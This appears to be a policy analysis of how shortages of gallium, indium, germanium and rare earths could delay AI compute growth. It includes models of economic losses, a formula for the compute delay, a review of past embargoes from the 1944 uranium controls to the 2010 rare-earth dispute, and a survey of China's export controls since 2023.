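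A stockpile also has to hold the right form of the material. Gallium metal doesn't help a laser maker unless another company can turn it into wafers of the right quality.

### Who gets what is left

When supply falls short, the remaining material goes to whoever can pay the most, unless a government decides otherwise. AI companies and their suppliers are well placed to outbid other buyers because they need so little of each material per dollar of product.

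In an indium shortage, television makers would stop bidding long before transceiver makers did. Even with heavy production losses, a transceiver with eight lasers requires only about 8 milligrams of indium. If manufacturers accept one extra dollar of cost per transceiver, they can pay an additional $125 a gram, or $125,000 a kilogram. The same price rise would add about $100 to the cost of a television with a one-square-metre screen, which holds about 0.8 grams of indium in a conducting layer 150 nanometres thick.

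How a shortage is divided among users can matter as much as its size. Suppose gallium supply falls by 40% and AI hardware accounts for 10% of demand. AI hardware makers would lose 40% of their gallium if every user lost the same proportion, but none if they outbid the other users.

Outbidding other buyers has limits, though. Chinese officials can refuse an export licence because of the end user, however much the buyer offers, so buyers can bid only for metal that comes from elsewhere or has already left China. Governments may also reserve some of that metal for defence. AI companies don't buy gallium themselves, so a small wafer supplier several steps up the chain may not know that a data centre would have paid fifty times the usual price. Bidding helps least where AI is already a main customer, as it is for indium phosphide lasers, because there is no large group of lower bidders to take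 wafers from.

### The Geological Survey's estimate

The USGS combined several of these effects in a 2024 model to estimate how much a year without China's net exports of gallium or germanium would cost the US economy.

The model starts with the market outside China. The USGS estimated a supply elasticity of 0.40 and a demand elasticity of −0.53 for gallium, and 0.69 and −0.245 for germanium. China's net gallium exports were about 159 tonnes in 2022. If these exports stop completely, the price outside China rises to just over 2.5 times its old level, and the quantity available falls by 39.5%.

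At 2.58 times the old price, buyers want 60.5% of what they used before (2.58^−0.53 = 0.605). Producers outside China add output equal to about 46% of the old consumption (2.58^0.40 = 1.46). Supply from outside China therefore has to replace more than half of what the stoppage removes.

That response looks optimistic. It amounts to as much as 85 tonnes of additional gallium within a year, and in the USGS's central case it uses nearly all the spare capacity outside China, including mothballed plants. The USGS itself wasn't sure that these plants could start quickly. In 2025, after China had banned gallium sales to the United States, producers outside China made about 9 tonnes. Buyers in other countries could still get Chinese metal, which weakened the incentive to reopen plants, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Even so, the low output is a reason to take seriously the USGS's high-impact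 case, in which the spare capacity runs out once China withholds just over 41% of its exports.

Germanium is less vulnerable because more of it exists outside China. Stopping China's 35 tonnes of net exports raises the price by 26% and reduces the quantity by 5.5%. Inventories alone could offset the loss of up to 58% of those exports for the year.

The second stage converts the missing metal into lost GDP. It uses input-output tables, which record what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. An optimisation routine looks for the pattern of production closest to the one before the disruption, without using more gallium or germanium than remains. The USGS also estimated how much of each industry's output needs the metal, so losing gallium at first affects only part of the semiconductor industry's output. Industries that buy semiconductors can then lose output too.

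A complete stop in gallium exports would reduce US GDP by $3.1 billion, or about 0.013%, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Nearly half of that loss would fall on semiconductor makers. For germanium, the loss would be $0.4 billion ($0.01 billion to $1.1 billion). Losing both metals would cost $3.4 billion ($1.7 billion to $9.0 billion), slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, because some industries need both.

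In the model, higher prices cause only 6.1% of the GDP loss for gallium and 2.2% for germanium. Production lost for lack of the metal causes the rest, as the cost-share formula would suggest.

The estimate has serious gaps as a guide to AI. Its data come from 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom greatly increased data centres' purchases of accelerators and optical links. The model covers metals, compounds and wafers that American industry uses, but not foreign-made devices that might become unavailable if their makers couldn't get Chinese material. Much of the hardware in American data centres comes from Asian factories, so a shortage there could delay an American AI cluster without being counted in the $3.1 billion. The model also treats different forms of each metal as interchangeable, an assumption that is least accurate for laser wafers.

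CSIS was more alarmed about gallium, arguing in a brief that some analysts had played down the danger and that China could use the metal to do significant economic harm to the United States and its allies. The two positions can be reconciled, because a loss of 0.013% of GDP can still be severe for a radar manufacturer or a laser company.

The USGS has since extended the method to 84 mineral commodities. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) modelled more than 1,200 disruptions with data for 2023 and multiplied the loss in each scenario by its estimated probability. The results range from an expected loss of nearly $4.5 billion for the worst material to an expected gain of $33 million. A gain is possible because domestic producers profit when foreign supply disappears. Any material with an expected loss above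 $2 million a year qualified for the critical minerals list. These figures aren't directly comparable with the $3.1 billion for gallium, which is the loss if the disruption happens.

### The $6.5 trillion figure

The IEA's best-known estimate is about two thousand times larger than the USGS's. In its April analysis, the agency estimated that $6.5 trillion a year of downstream production outside China would be at risk if China fully implemented the rare-earth controls it had announced in 2025. That includes over $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The controls include a licence requirement for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. China suspended the October 2025 part of the controls for a year.

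This number measures exposure, the value of production that depends on rare earths in some way. Bogmans and colleagues illustrate a similar measure with a $100,000 truck that contains a rare-earth catalyst. The whole $100,000 counts as exposed, even though the catalyst costs a tiny fraction of that. World trade in rare-earth compounds, metals and magnets came to about $7.4 billion in 2024, so each dollar of traded material corresponds to almost $900 of exposed production.

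Getting from exposure to expected loss takes several more steps. Someone has to estimate how likely the disruption is, how long it would last and how much production would stop after companies had used their stocks and found substitutes. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year of a three-month disruption that stops a fifth of the exposed production. The expected loss is then

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $6.5 trillion = $32.5 billion

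These inputs are invented, but they show that reasonable assumptions can shrink the headline figure by a factor of 200. Even the smaller figure measures lost sales, which overstate the car industry's lost GDP because a car's price includes steel, tyres and electronics from other companies.

A shortage can also reduce GDP by more than the value of the activity that depends directly on the material. Bogmans and colleagues calculated that activity dependent on rare earths contributed $155 billion to US GDP in 2017, or 0.8% of the total. Yet in their short-run scenario, an 80% cut in rare-earth supply reduces US GDP by 1.5%, because carmakers and electronics companies buy from and sell to so many other businesses.

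Little of the $6.5 trillion relates to AI. Cars alone account for over $3 trillion. According to *Study*, a National Association of Manufacturers news item, cars, other transport and electronics together make up almost 85%. That leaves about $1 trillion for all remaining sectors, including defence and data centres, although some AI hardware may be counted under electronics.

### From missing hardware to lost time

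For AI, the more useful measure is how far a shortage would set back the growth of compute. Let C(t) be the total compute installed at time t, growing at a continuous rate g, so that C(t) = C(0) × e^(gt). A disruption begins at time 0 and lasts until T. During that period the industry fails to install a fraction f of the compute it would have added, and doesn't make up the loss afterwards. At the end it has

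C(T) − f × (C(T) − C(0))

The delay is the time between the date when compute would have reached this level without the disruption and the date when it actually did. Solving for it gives

Delay = (1/g) × ln[ C(T) / (C(T) − f × (C(T) − C(0))) ]

Suppose compute triples every year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Over six months it grows by a factor of √3, from 1 to 1.732. If the industry loses 10% of the additions, compute reaches only 1.659, and the formula gives a delay of 0.039 years, or 14 days. If it loses all of them, the delay is the full six months.

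| Share of additions lost | Disruption of six months | Disruption of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 days | 23 days |
| 25% | 37 days | 61 days |
| 50% | 79 days | 135 days |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |

The delay depends little on how fast compute grows. For a 10% loss over six months, the delay is 16 days if compute doubles every year and 11 days if it grows tenfold every year. The delay cannot exceed the share of hardware lost times the length of the shortage (f × T), which here is 18 days. To cause a delay of many months, a shortage has to block a large share of new hardware for a long time.

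The result depends more on what is assumed to happen after the shortage. The delay stays at 14 days only if compute resumes the same percentage growth from its lower level. If companies install the amounts they had originally planned, the missing hardware becomes a shrinking share of the total, and the delay falls below five days after another year. If they also make up the lost production, the delay disappears. The formula ignores hardware that fails or is retired, so a shortage that also stopped repairs and replacements could cause a longer delay.

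The biggest uncertainty is f, the share of AI hardware that goes unbuilt, which can be very different from the share of the mineral that goes missing. In the USGS's gallium scenario, if a complete stop lasts a year, AI hardware loses the same 39.5% of its supply as other users, and designers can neither use less gallium nor replace it, the delay is about 100 days. If manufacturers also start with three months' stock, it covers the gap for around seven and a half months, leaving a shortage of less than five months and a delay of about 47 days. Rapid growth in demand would use up the stock sooner. If AI buyers can outbid other users, there is no delay as long as they need less than the 60% of supply that remains.

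They almost certainly need much less than that today, because the devices contain so little gallium. The margin could be thinner by 2030, when the IEA's upper estimate for data centres' gallium demand is around 90 tonnes worldwide. The USGS scenario leaves roughly 110 tonnes outside China.

A cluster needs accelerators, power supplies and optical links together, so the scarcest component limits how many clusters can be built. The effects of shortages in several materials therefore don't simply add up. If a shortage of lasers holds back 30% of new clusters, a simultaneous 20% shortfall in power supplies may cause no further delay.

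How quickly the industry can catch up also depends on which component runs short. If lasers are missing, factories can keep making accelerators and store them until the lasers arrive. Data centres can then install the stored hardware quickly and make up much of the delay. A yttrium shortage that shuts down etching tools is harder to recover from, because a chip factory that was already running at full capacity has no spare time to make the lost chips later.

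## What happened when states withheld materials before?

The harm a shortage does depends on how fast the people cut off can find more of the material or learn to do without it. Governments have withheld materials many times, sometimes to limit what the other side could build (denial) and sometimes to win a concession (bargaining). When bargaining, some only threatened to cut off supplies. A measure can fail as denial and still succeed as bargaining, so judging whether it worked requires knowing the government's aim.

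### Uranium, 1944–1949

The closest parallel to withholding a material to slow a rival's technology is the Combined Development Trust. The United States and Britain founded it in 1944 to buy up the world's uranium, along with thorium, which reactors can turn into bomb material. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted to secure ore for the project and keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff compiled information on deposits in more than fifty countries, and the money passed through his personal bank account to hide it from Congress. The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose output Belgium agreed to sell only to the Trust. Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) gives a full history of this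 diplomacy.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, estimated that the Trust controlled 97% of uranium output and about 65% of the thorium supply. But the uranium figure covered only countries that already produced it. Of the large low-grade deposits that might come into production in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the Trust's countries held 35%, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves called Russian ore far inferior and doubted that the Soviet Union could use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

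In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin traces three forecasts of a Soviet bomb that Groves gave in three months of 1945: 7 to 10 years for a normal peacetime programme, then 5 to 20 years, then 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. American intelligence expected a bomb sooner. An October 1946 estimate, which the CIA quotes in its account of the episode, put the first one between 1950 and 1953.

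The Soviet Union was short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how Soviet geologists had spent decades on scattered, low-grade deposits in Central Asia, and how a large wartime search found nothing new. In May 1945 the main Soviet atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how physicists in secret-police uniforms then searched occupied Germany for more. One group found nearly 100 tons in a bombed factory north of Berlin. Two others followed a company's shipping records to a town called Neustadt. Germany has about twenty towns with that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the searchers found over 100 tons of oxide in the last of the ten they visited, in barrels at a leather tannery.

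The teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. If all of it was ordinary uranium oxide, about 85% uranium by weight, it contained some 250 tons of the metal. The first Soviet research reactor needed 46 tons and the first plutonium reactor 150, so the German stock would have been enough for both. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo, so part of the fuel in those reactors may have come from the Trust's own most valued mine.

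The Soviet Union then turned to new mines. In November 1945 it signed a secret treaty with Czechoslovakia that made it the only buyer of uranium from Jáchymov. According to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, nobody knew in August 1945 that the richest deposits in Europe lay just across the border in Saxony. Groves's letter had listed China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as unexplored areas that might contain uranium, but had not mentioned Saxony. The mining company Wismut dates the first Saxon output, 17.2 tonnes, to 1946. Wismut's *State within the GDR state* records that its mines produced 216,350 tonnes over 45 years, the fourth-largest total in the world.

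The Trust failed to prevent a Soviet bomb, which was first tested on 29 August 1949, but it probably delayed it. Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviet project. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, believed that the 300 tons of German uranium acquired in 1945 had saved a year, which also suggests that the shortage was causing delays.

Groves made two mistakes. He assumed that the known uranium deposits were the only ones, although hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because it had so few uses. He also judged Soviet ore by what it would cost, but Stalin was willing to pay any price and to send prisoners down the mines, a possibility Groves had allowed for in his proviso about disregarding costs.

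### Nitrates and helium

Before 1914, explosives and fertiliser both depended on nitrates, and the deserts of northern Chile supplied more than half of the world's traded nitrogen. Germany was the largest customer. When the First World War began, the British navy cut off Germany's supply.

Germany already had a substitute, on a small scale. The chemist Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 how to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen in the air, using high pressure and a catalyst. Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and the chemical company BASF opened the first plant in 1913. Chemists also knew how to burn ammonia over platinum to make nitric acid, which could be turned into nitrates. In the autumn of 1914 Bosch promised the army that BASF could do this in bulk, and by the following spring it did. A much larger plant opened at Leuna in 1917.

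The Haber-Bosch process existed before the blockade, but the blockade turned one new factory into an industry by creating a customer who would pay for any quantity at any price. The blockade still did harm, because the army took the nitrogen first, farmers got far less than before the war, and harvests fell. Chile, which had withheld nothing, suffered the lasting damage, because synthetic nitrogen took most of its market between the wars.

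By contrast, withholding helium did hold back German airships. In the 1920s and 1930s nearly all of the world's helium came from American gas fields, and a 1927 law restricted its export. German engineers had designed the airship *Hindenburg* for helium but had to fill it with flammable hydrogen. It caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. Congress then loosened the law, but after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to approve the sale of helium to Germany, and the country's next airship never carried paying passengers.

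Withholding helium from Germany was about as clear a success as denial has had. The United States was the only source, helium could not be made chemically, and hydrogen, the only substitute, had just killed people in a disaster captured on newsreel. But aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway, so Germany had no reason to spend as much on getting helium as the Soviet Union later spent on getting uranium.

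### Oil, 1941

In the summer of 1941 the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Japan had been at war in China for four years, and in July its troops moved into the south of French Indochina. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, joined the freeze. Japan could still apply for licences to buy some American oil, but officials in Washington never released the money to pay for it. Historians still argue over whether Roosevelt meant the freeze to become a total embargo.

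Japan had roughly two years of oil in storage, and less if its fleet went to war. Each month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed, so the stock worked as a deadline, whereas a stockpile normally gives the target time to adjust. The American terms required withdrawal from China and Indochina, which no Japanese government of the time would accept. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and within months it had seized the Dutch oilfields.

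The oil embargo shaped when and where Japan attacked, though it did not cause the war by itself, since the conflict over China was already years old. Japan had no oil to develop at home and could not produce a substitute in time, but its army was within reach of another country's supply.

### Did China embargo Japan in 2010?

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. On 21 September Japanese traders began reporting that rare-earth cargoes were stuck in Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 25 September, and some shipments resumed a few days later, but delays continued well into November. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) puts the stoppage at nearly two months.

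China denied halting shipments, and its commerce minister suggested that companies might have paused them out of patriotism. Some scholars have since doubted that there was an embargo at all, and East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) raises the same question. The sceptics point out that Japanese import statistics show no clear gap that autumn, and that China had already cut its export quotas in July, before the collision.

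The evidence on the other side is better. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 companies that autumn. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported obstacles. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) reports that about a quarter had met new paperwork they couldn't complete, 35% had been denied licences, and 45% had had goods stopped at customs.

The quota cut can't easily explain why shipments stopped on a particular Tuesday. Wang, Cook and Teixeira report in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that traders did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October, and that even firms with plenty left had been "dissuaded" from shipping. The import statistics can't settle the matter because they are monthly and combine cheap cerium with costly dysprosium, and cargo from elsewhere could have filled a gap. In 2012 an article in China's *People's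 Daily* more or less admitted that China had halted shipments. A deliberate stoppage is by far the most likely explanation, although no written order has come to light.

It is harder to say whether the stoppage worked. Japan released the captain four days after the cargoes stopped, but Japanese users probably had stocks for several months, so no factory was about to close. China had also put pressure on Japan by detaining four Japanese citizens, suspending official exchanges and discouraging tourism. If the stoppage influenced Japan, it did so as a warning. China gained nothing in the larger dispute. Japan's government bought three of the islands from their private owner in 2012, and China, though angry, did not stop rare-earth shipments again.

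### Quotas, prices and the WTO

The quotas lasted longer than the stoppage and affected every buyer outside China. In July 2010 China cut the allowance for the second half of the year by 72%, which brought the annual total down by almost 40%. The 2010 quota, at about 60% of the 2009 quota, was still larger than what exporters had shipped in 2009. Erickson (2019) cites trade data showing that they had used only 66% of their quota in 2008 and 53% in 2009.

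Even so, by 2011 terbium and europium cost about ten times as much as before, and cerium 45 times as much. Demand was recovering from the 2009 recession, and buyers had good reason to hoard because they had just seen shipments stop. The form of the restriction probably added to the rise in cerium's price. Because the quota limited total tonnage, a tonne of cheap cerium used up as much of it as a tonne of expensive dysprosium, so exporters wanted a large premium to ship cerium.

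In March 2012 the United States, Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas and taxes on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. WTO rules forbid most export quotas, and China had promised when it joined in 2001 to give up most export taxes. China replied that it was conserving an exhaustible resource, which the rules permit. A panel rejected this defence in 2014, finding that the quotas served industrial policy because they left Chinese manufacturers with cheap rare earths that foreign rivals couldn't get. China lost its appeal later that year. In 2015 it replaced the quotas with export licences and the export taxes with a tax on mining.

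The ruling was a clear legal victory, but the quotas ended nearly three years after the complaint, and prices had peaked before the case began. The ruling also did not affect licensing, which China relies on in its present controls and justifies on security grounds.

### How buyers adjusted

In a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz offered another explanation for the fall in prices. He wrote that smugglers moved large amounts of material out of China, and that some exporters turned rare earths into simple alloys that the quota did not cover, a loophole that China partly closed in May 2011. Oil refiners found they could use less lanthanum in their catalysts. Some manufacturers had used the strongest magnets only because they were cheap, and now switched to weaker ones.

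Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the episode as a best-case test of economic sanctions, because China had a near-monopoly and rare earths are hard to replace. But they find that adjustments throughout the market limited the economic cost to Japan. Those adjustments depended on there being many buyers, some of whom needed the material less urgently and could stop buying, which left material for the rest.

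New mines contributed less, and later. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a rich deposit and an unfinished refinery in Malaysia. The refinery began producing in 2013, after prices had collapsed. Lynas survived because its Japanese lenders, who were in effect paying for a secure supply, were patient and later eased the terms. The American company Molycorp had no such backer, and its investors had bet on the price. It reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015 and shut the mine again. New owners restarted it in 2018.

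Vekasi measures how concentrated each country's import sources were, using a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which usually has a maximum of 10,000. Japan's index fell from a little over 8,000 before the dispute to between 4,000 and 5,000 a few years later. The American index started at about the same level but fell only to a little above 6,000. Since both countries faced the same quotas and prices, Vekasi concludes that political coercion, which only Japan had suffered, caused the difference. That is plausible, though Japan also bought more than half of China's rare-earth exports and so had more to lose.

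Japan also bought less. CIGS (2012) reports that imports fell from 28,500 tons in 2010 to 6,100 tons in the first half of 2012, a 57% drop when the half-year figure is annualized. (CIGS gives 67%, which doesn't match its own figures.) Much of the drop came from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and a weak economy, rather than from efforts to use less.

### Did the restrictions make foreign industry more inventive?

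Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, make the stronger claim that the restrictions backfired, because foreign industries that used rare earths innovated so much in response that they grew faster than other industries.

When a material's price rises, the industries that cannot easily replace it have the most to gain from inventing ways to use less of it. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is 0.2 and the price rises tenfold, producers cut their use of the material, relative to other inputs, by a factor of only 10^0.2, or about 1.6. They then spend 6.3 times as much on it as before, so an invention that saves a tenth of the material is worth about six times as much. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on the material falls, and so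 does the incentive to invent ways to save it.

To test this, Alfaro and colleagues gave each manufacturing industry a score for its exposure:

Sensitivity = Σ (the industry's total requirement for an element × how hard that element is to replace)

The sum covers the rare-earth elements. The requirement includes rare earths in purchased parts, and the difficulty of replacement is scored from 0 (perfect substitutes) to 100 (no substitutes), based on experts' views of 2008 technology. GPT-4 sorted about 30,000 rare-earth patents by industry and identified those that described ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them. The study covers the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018 and tests whether highly exposed industries diverged from less exposed ones in the same region after 2010, controlling for each industry's overall patenting, subsidies and export demand.

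Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which made them about 3% higher after nine years. Neither effect appeared in China, where rare earths stayed cheap. Productivity in exposed industries also rose faster outside China and more slowly in China.

The weaknesses are mostly in the details. For the United States alone, the effect on export growth is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero; the overall result comes from Europe and, above all, Japan. GPT-4's interpretation of "improving the use of rare earths" was broad, since the paper's example of a qualifying patent is a rubber for golf balls made with a neodymium catalyst. The rapid growth of electric cars and wind turbines in the same years could also explain the results, so the comparison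 with the same industries in China is especially important. The effects remain in that comparison.

A comparison between industries also can't reveal a loss that all of them shared, so Alfaro and colleagues use a model of world trade to look for one. If technology is held fixed, countries outside China lose considerable income and China gains a good deal, but the foreign losses almost disappear once firms can innovate. The backfire is thus a long-run result, and we can infer little from it about the first year or two, when a shortage of an AI component would do the damage.

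The extra patenting also faded after 2015, once China had lifted the quotas. Together with Molycorp's bankruptcy, this suggests that buyers adapt only while the pressure lasts. If a supplier lifts its restrictions soon enough, its customers may be just as dependent on it a decade later.

### Shocks to chipmaking

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print; and fluorinated polyimide, used in screens. Japanese firms made around 70% of the world's high-purity hydrogen fluoride and 90% of the other two. Exporters had been able to ship for years under one general permit, but now had to apply for each contract and wait up to 90 days. Japan cited security, but South Koreans saw the controls as retaliation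 for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War.

Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's memory chips, had only weeks or months of stock of the restricted materials, but no chip factory stopped production. Japan approved the first photoresist licence in August, and Samsung bought more from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, which the new permit rules did not cover. South Korean firms learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride, and imports of the Japanese product fell by more than four-fifths. Photoresist was much harder to make, and most of it still came from Japan years later.

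Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president had agreed to compensate the victims from a Korean fund. That was roughly what Japan wanted, but it took almost four years and a change of government in Seoul, so little of the result can be credited to the controls. Meanwhile, Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost their best customer.

The neon shortage of 2022 was an unintended result of war. Most lithography machines, though not the newest extreme ultraviolet ones, use lasers that run on a gas mixture made up largely of neon. Steelworks can collect neon as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air. Two Ukrainian companies, in Mariupol and Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade supply, and both shut down within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Prices rose more than tenfold in places, but chipmakers again kept running. They were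 prepared because neon prices had also shot up after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which had led them to build stocks, find second suppliers and adjust their lasers to use less gas. Chinese and South Korean plants expanded output, and by 2023 the price had collapsed.

In June 2017, a blockade of Qatar by its neighbours shut plants that supplied about a quarter of the world's helium. The plants restarted within weeks, once exporters found another shipping route, so the cut was too short to show what chipmakers would do without helium.

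All of these shocks were partial or brief, and chipmakers could outbid nearly everyone else for what remained. They show that the industry copes well with losing half its supply of a gas for a few months, but nobody has yet cut it off for a year from a material it can't replace.

### When does withholding work?

| Case | Aim | Share controlled | Duration | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
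| Uranium, against the Soviet Union | Denial | 97% of known output | 1944–1949 | Seized stocks, new mines | Bomb delayed, perhaps by a year or more |
| Nitrates, against Germany | Denial | Nearly all German imports | 1914–1918 | Synthetic ammonia | Munitions continued, farms went short |
| Helium, against Germany | Denial | Nearly all world output | 1927–1938 | Hydrogen | Passenger airships abandoned |
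| Oil, against Japan | Bargaining | Four-fifths of Japan's supply from the US alone | July–December 1941 | Seized oilfields | War |
| Rare-earth shipments to Japan | Bargaining | Over 90% of world output | About two months, 2010 | Stocks, then new suppliers | Captain freed, islands still disputed |
| Rare-earth quotas | Cheap inputs for Chinese industry | Over 90% of world output | 2010–2015 | Thrift, smuggling, a few mines | Defeat at the WTO, dominance kept |
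| Chip chemicals, against South Korea | Bargaining, by most accounts | 70–90% of world output | 2019–2023 | Licences, other plants | No factory stopped |

Market share was high in every row of the table, so it explains little of the difference in outcomes. The target's alternatives, and how much it was willing to spend on them, explain more. Withholding helium worked because Germany had no other source and little reason to seek one. Withholding uranium worked only until a government that ignored cost had opened new mines. Withholding nitrates was the least effective, because a working factory already existed when the blockade began, so Germany only had to expand an existing process.

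Success in bargaining seems to depend more on the size of the demand. Releasing one fishing captain was quick and easy. Withdrawing from China would have meant giving up Japan's main war aim, and the oil cutoff only made fighting look more urgent. Speed helps the side that withholds, because a target is most frightened before it learns how well it can adjust.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases that are not a random sample. Governments tend to restrict materials where they expect to have leverage, so the cases provide little evidence about markets with many suppliers. Historians are also more likely to remember embargoes that ended in a war, a bomb or a famous invention. Researchers even disagree about which cases count as successes. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed a standard list of 115 sanctions episodes and accepted only five of the 40 that its compilers had counted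 as successes.

The bias probably hides successes as well as failures. If a threat works immediately, no embargo follows, and both sides may prefer not to publicise it. The 2010 episode appears in nearly every discussion of mineral controls because it produced a price spike, a government survey and a court case. No such record exists when an official delays a licence for six weeks until a foreign company drops a project.

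## What has China restricted since 2023?

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) publishes its current export controls as numbered announcements, with lists of goods, starting dates and legal grounds. By contrast, China never published an order for the 2010 stoppage of rare earth exports to Japan.

China's Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, lets the government ban or restrict dual-use exports to protect national security and national interests. More detailed regulations followed on 1 December 2024. Reuters counted 29 new or expanded Chinese export controls between October 2020 and February 2026, compared with six between 2015 and 2020, in an analysis published by The Business Times as *As Trump reins in China tech curbs, Beijing's export controls come of age*.

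### From gallium to rare earths

The table gives the date of each announcement. The gallium and germanium licences, for example, took effect on 1 August 2023.

| Announced | Control | What came just before | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June | In force |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Tighter US chip rules, 17 October | In force |
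| 15 August 2024 | Licences for antimony | Nothing obvious | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | US limits on memory chips and chipmaking tools, 2 December | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on all dual-use items to US military users | The same | In force |
| January 2025 | Limits on gallium-extraction technology | The same dispute over chips | In force |
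| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items | A 10% US tariff, the same day | In force |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Six announcements on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | US export limits extended to subsidiaries, 29 September | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

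The evidence linking each restriction to its trigger is mostly timing, since the announcements cite only national security and international obligations. But so many restrictions followed their triggers so closely that coincidence is hard to believe. Nath and Bean, in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*, read the sequence up to April 2025 as a calibrated response to foreign chip controls and tariffs.

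The December 2024 ban probably changed direct trade less than its wording suggests. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in 2024, according to Nath and Bean, although nobody had reported an outright licence refusal until that September. Licensing alone seems to have stopped the direct trade, so the ban mattered mainly because it threatened resellers in other countries.

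The February 2025 list matters for AI because it covers indium phosphide and two compounds that manufacturers use to grow layers of it.

The seven rare earths in the April list are samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most magnets, is not on it. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, suggests that China had a domestic motive as well as the tariffs. China imports much of its heavy rare-earth ore from Myanmar, where a rebel army had captured the mines and put a 20% levy on exports. Shipments in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier, so officials may have wanted to keep what they had for Chinese magnet makers. The tariffs might explain when China imposed the controls better than what the controls covered.

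Pillsbury, an American law firm, notes that MOFCOM exempted electronic components and products made from the controlled magnets. A hard disk assembled in China should therefore not need an export licence, though its magnet might have needed one if exported separately.

### The rules of 9 October 2025

Four of the six October announcements added goods to the licensing list: industrial diamonds, rare-earth processing equipment, lithium batteries and their graphite anodes, and five more rare earths. One of these, erbium, amplifies light in long-distance optical fibre. Another announcement covered rare-earth technology, including help repairing production lines abroad.

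Sanderson calls the October measures a reaction to US tariffs. In *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, the Chinese lawyers 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) describe them more broadly as a response to recent American restrictions. The broader reading fits better because Washington had extended its export blacklist ten days earlier to any company at least half owned by a listed one, and the remaining October announcement also contains a 50% ownership rule.

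That announcement, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), governs trade between foreign countries. For example, a Japanese company selling a dysprosium-bearing magnet to a German factory would need a permit from Beijing if the magnet came from China, if the company had made it with Chinese rare-earth technology, or if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with US content is 25%.

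Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, described the rules as restricting products with even trace Chinese content. That is true of cheap parts but not of expensive machines, because the test compares values:

value of listed Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the product ≥ 0.001

Take dysprosium at $960 a kilogram, roughly its European price in February 2026.

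| Product | Price | Dysprosium needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Small motor | $20 | 21 milligrams |
| AI server | $300,000 | 312 grams |
| Lithography machine | $100 million | 104 kilograms |

A server is unlikely to contain 312 grams of dysprosium, so the finished product would usually fall below the threshold. But its fans and disk drives might exceed it, and they often cross several borders before installation. Each seller would also have to give the next buyer a signed declaration of the Chinese rare earths' share of the item's value. A rise in the price of dysprosium could push a motor above the threshold without any change to its design.

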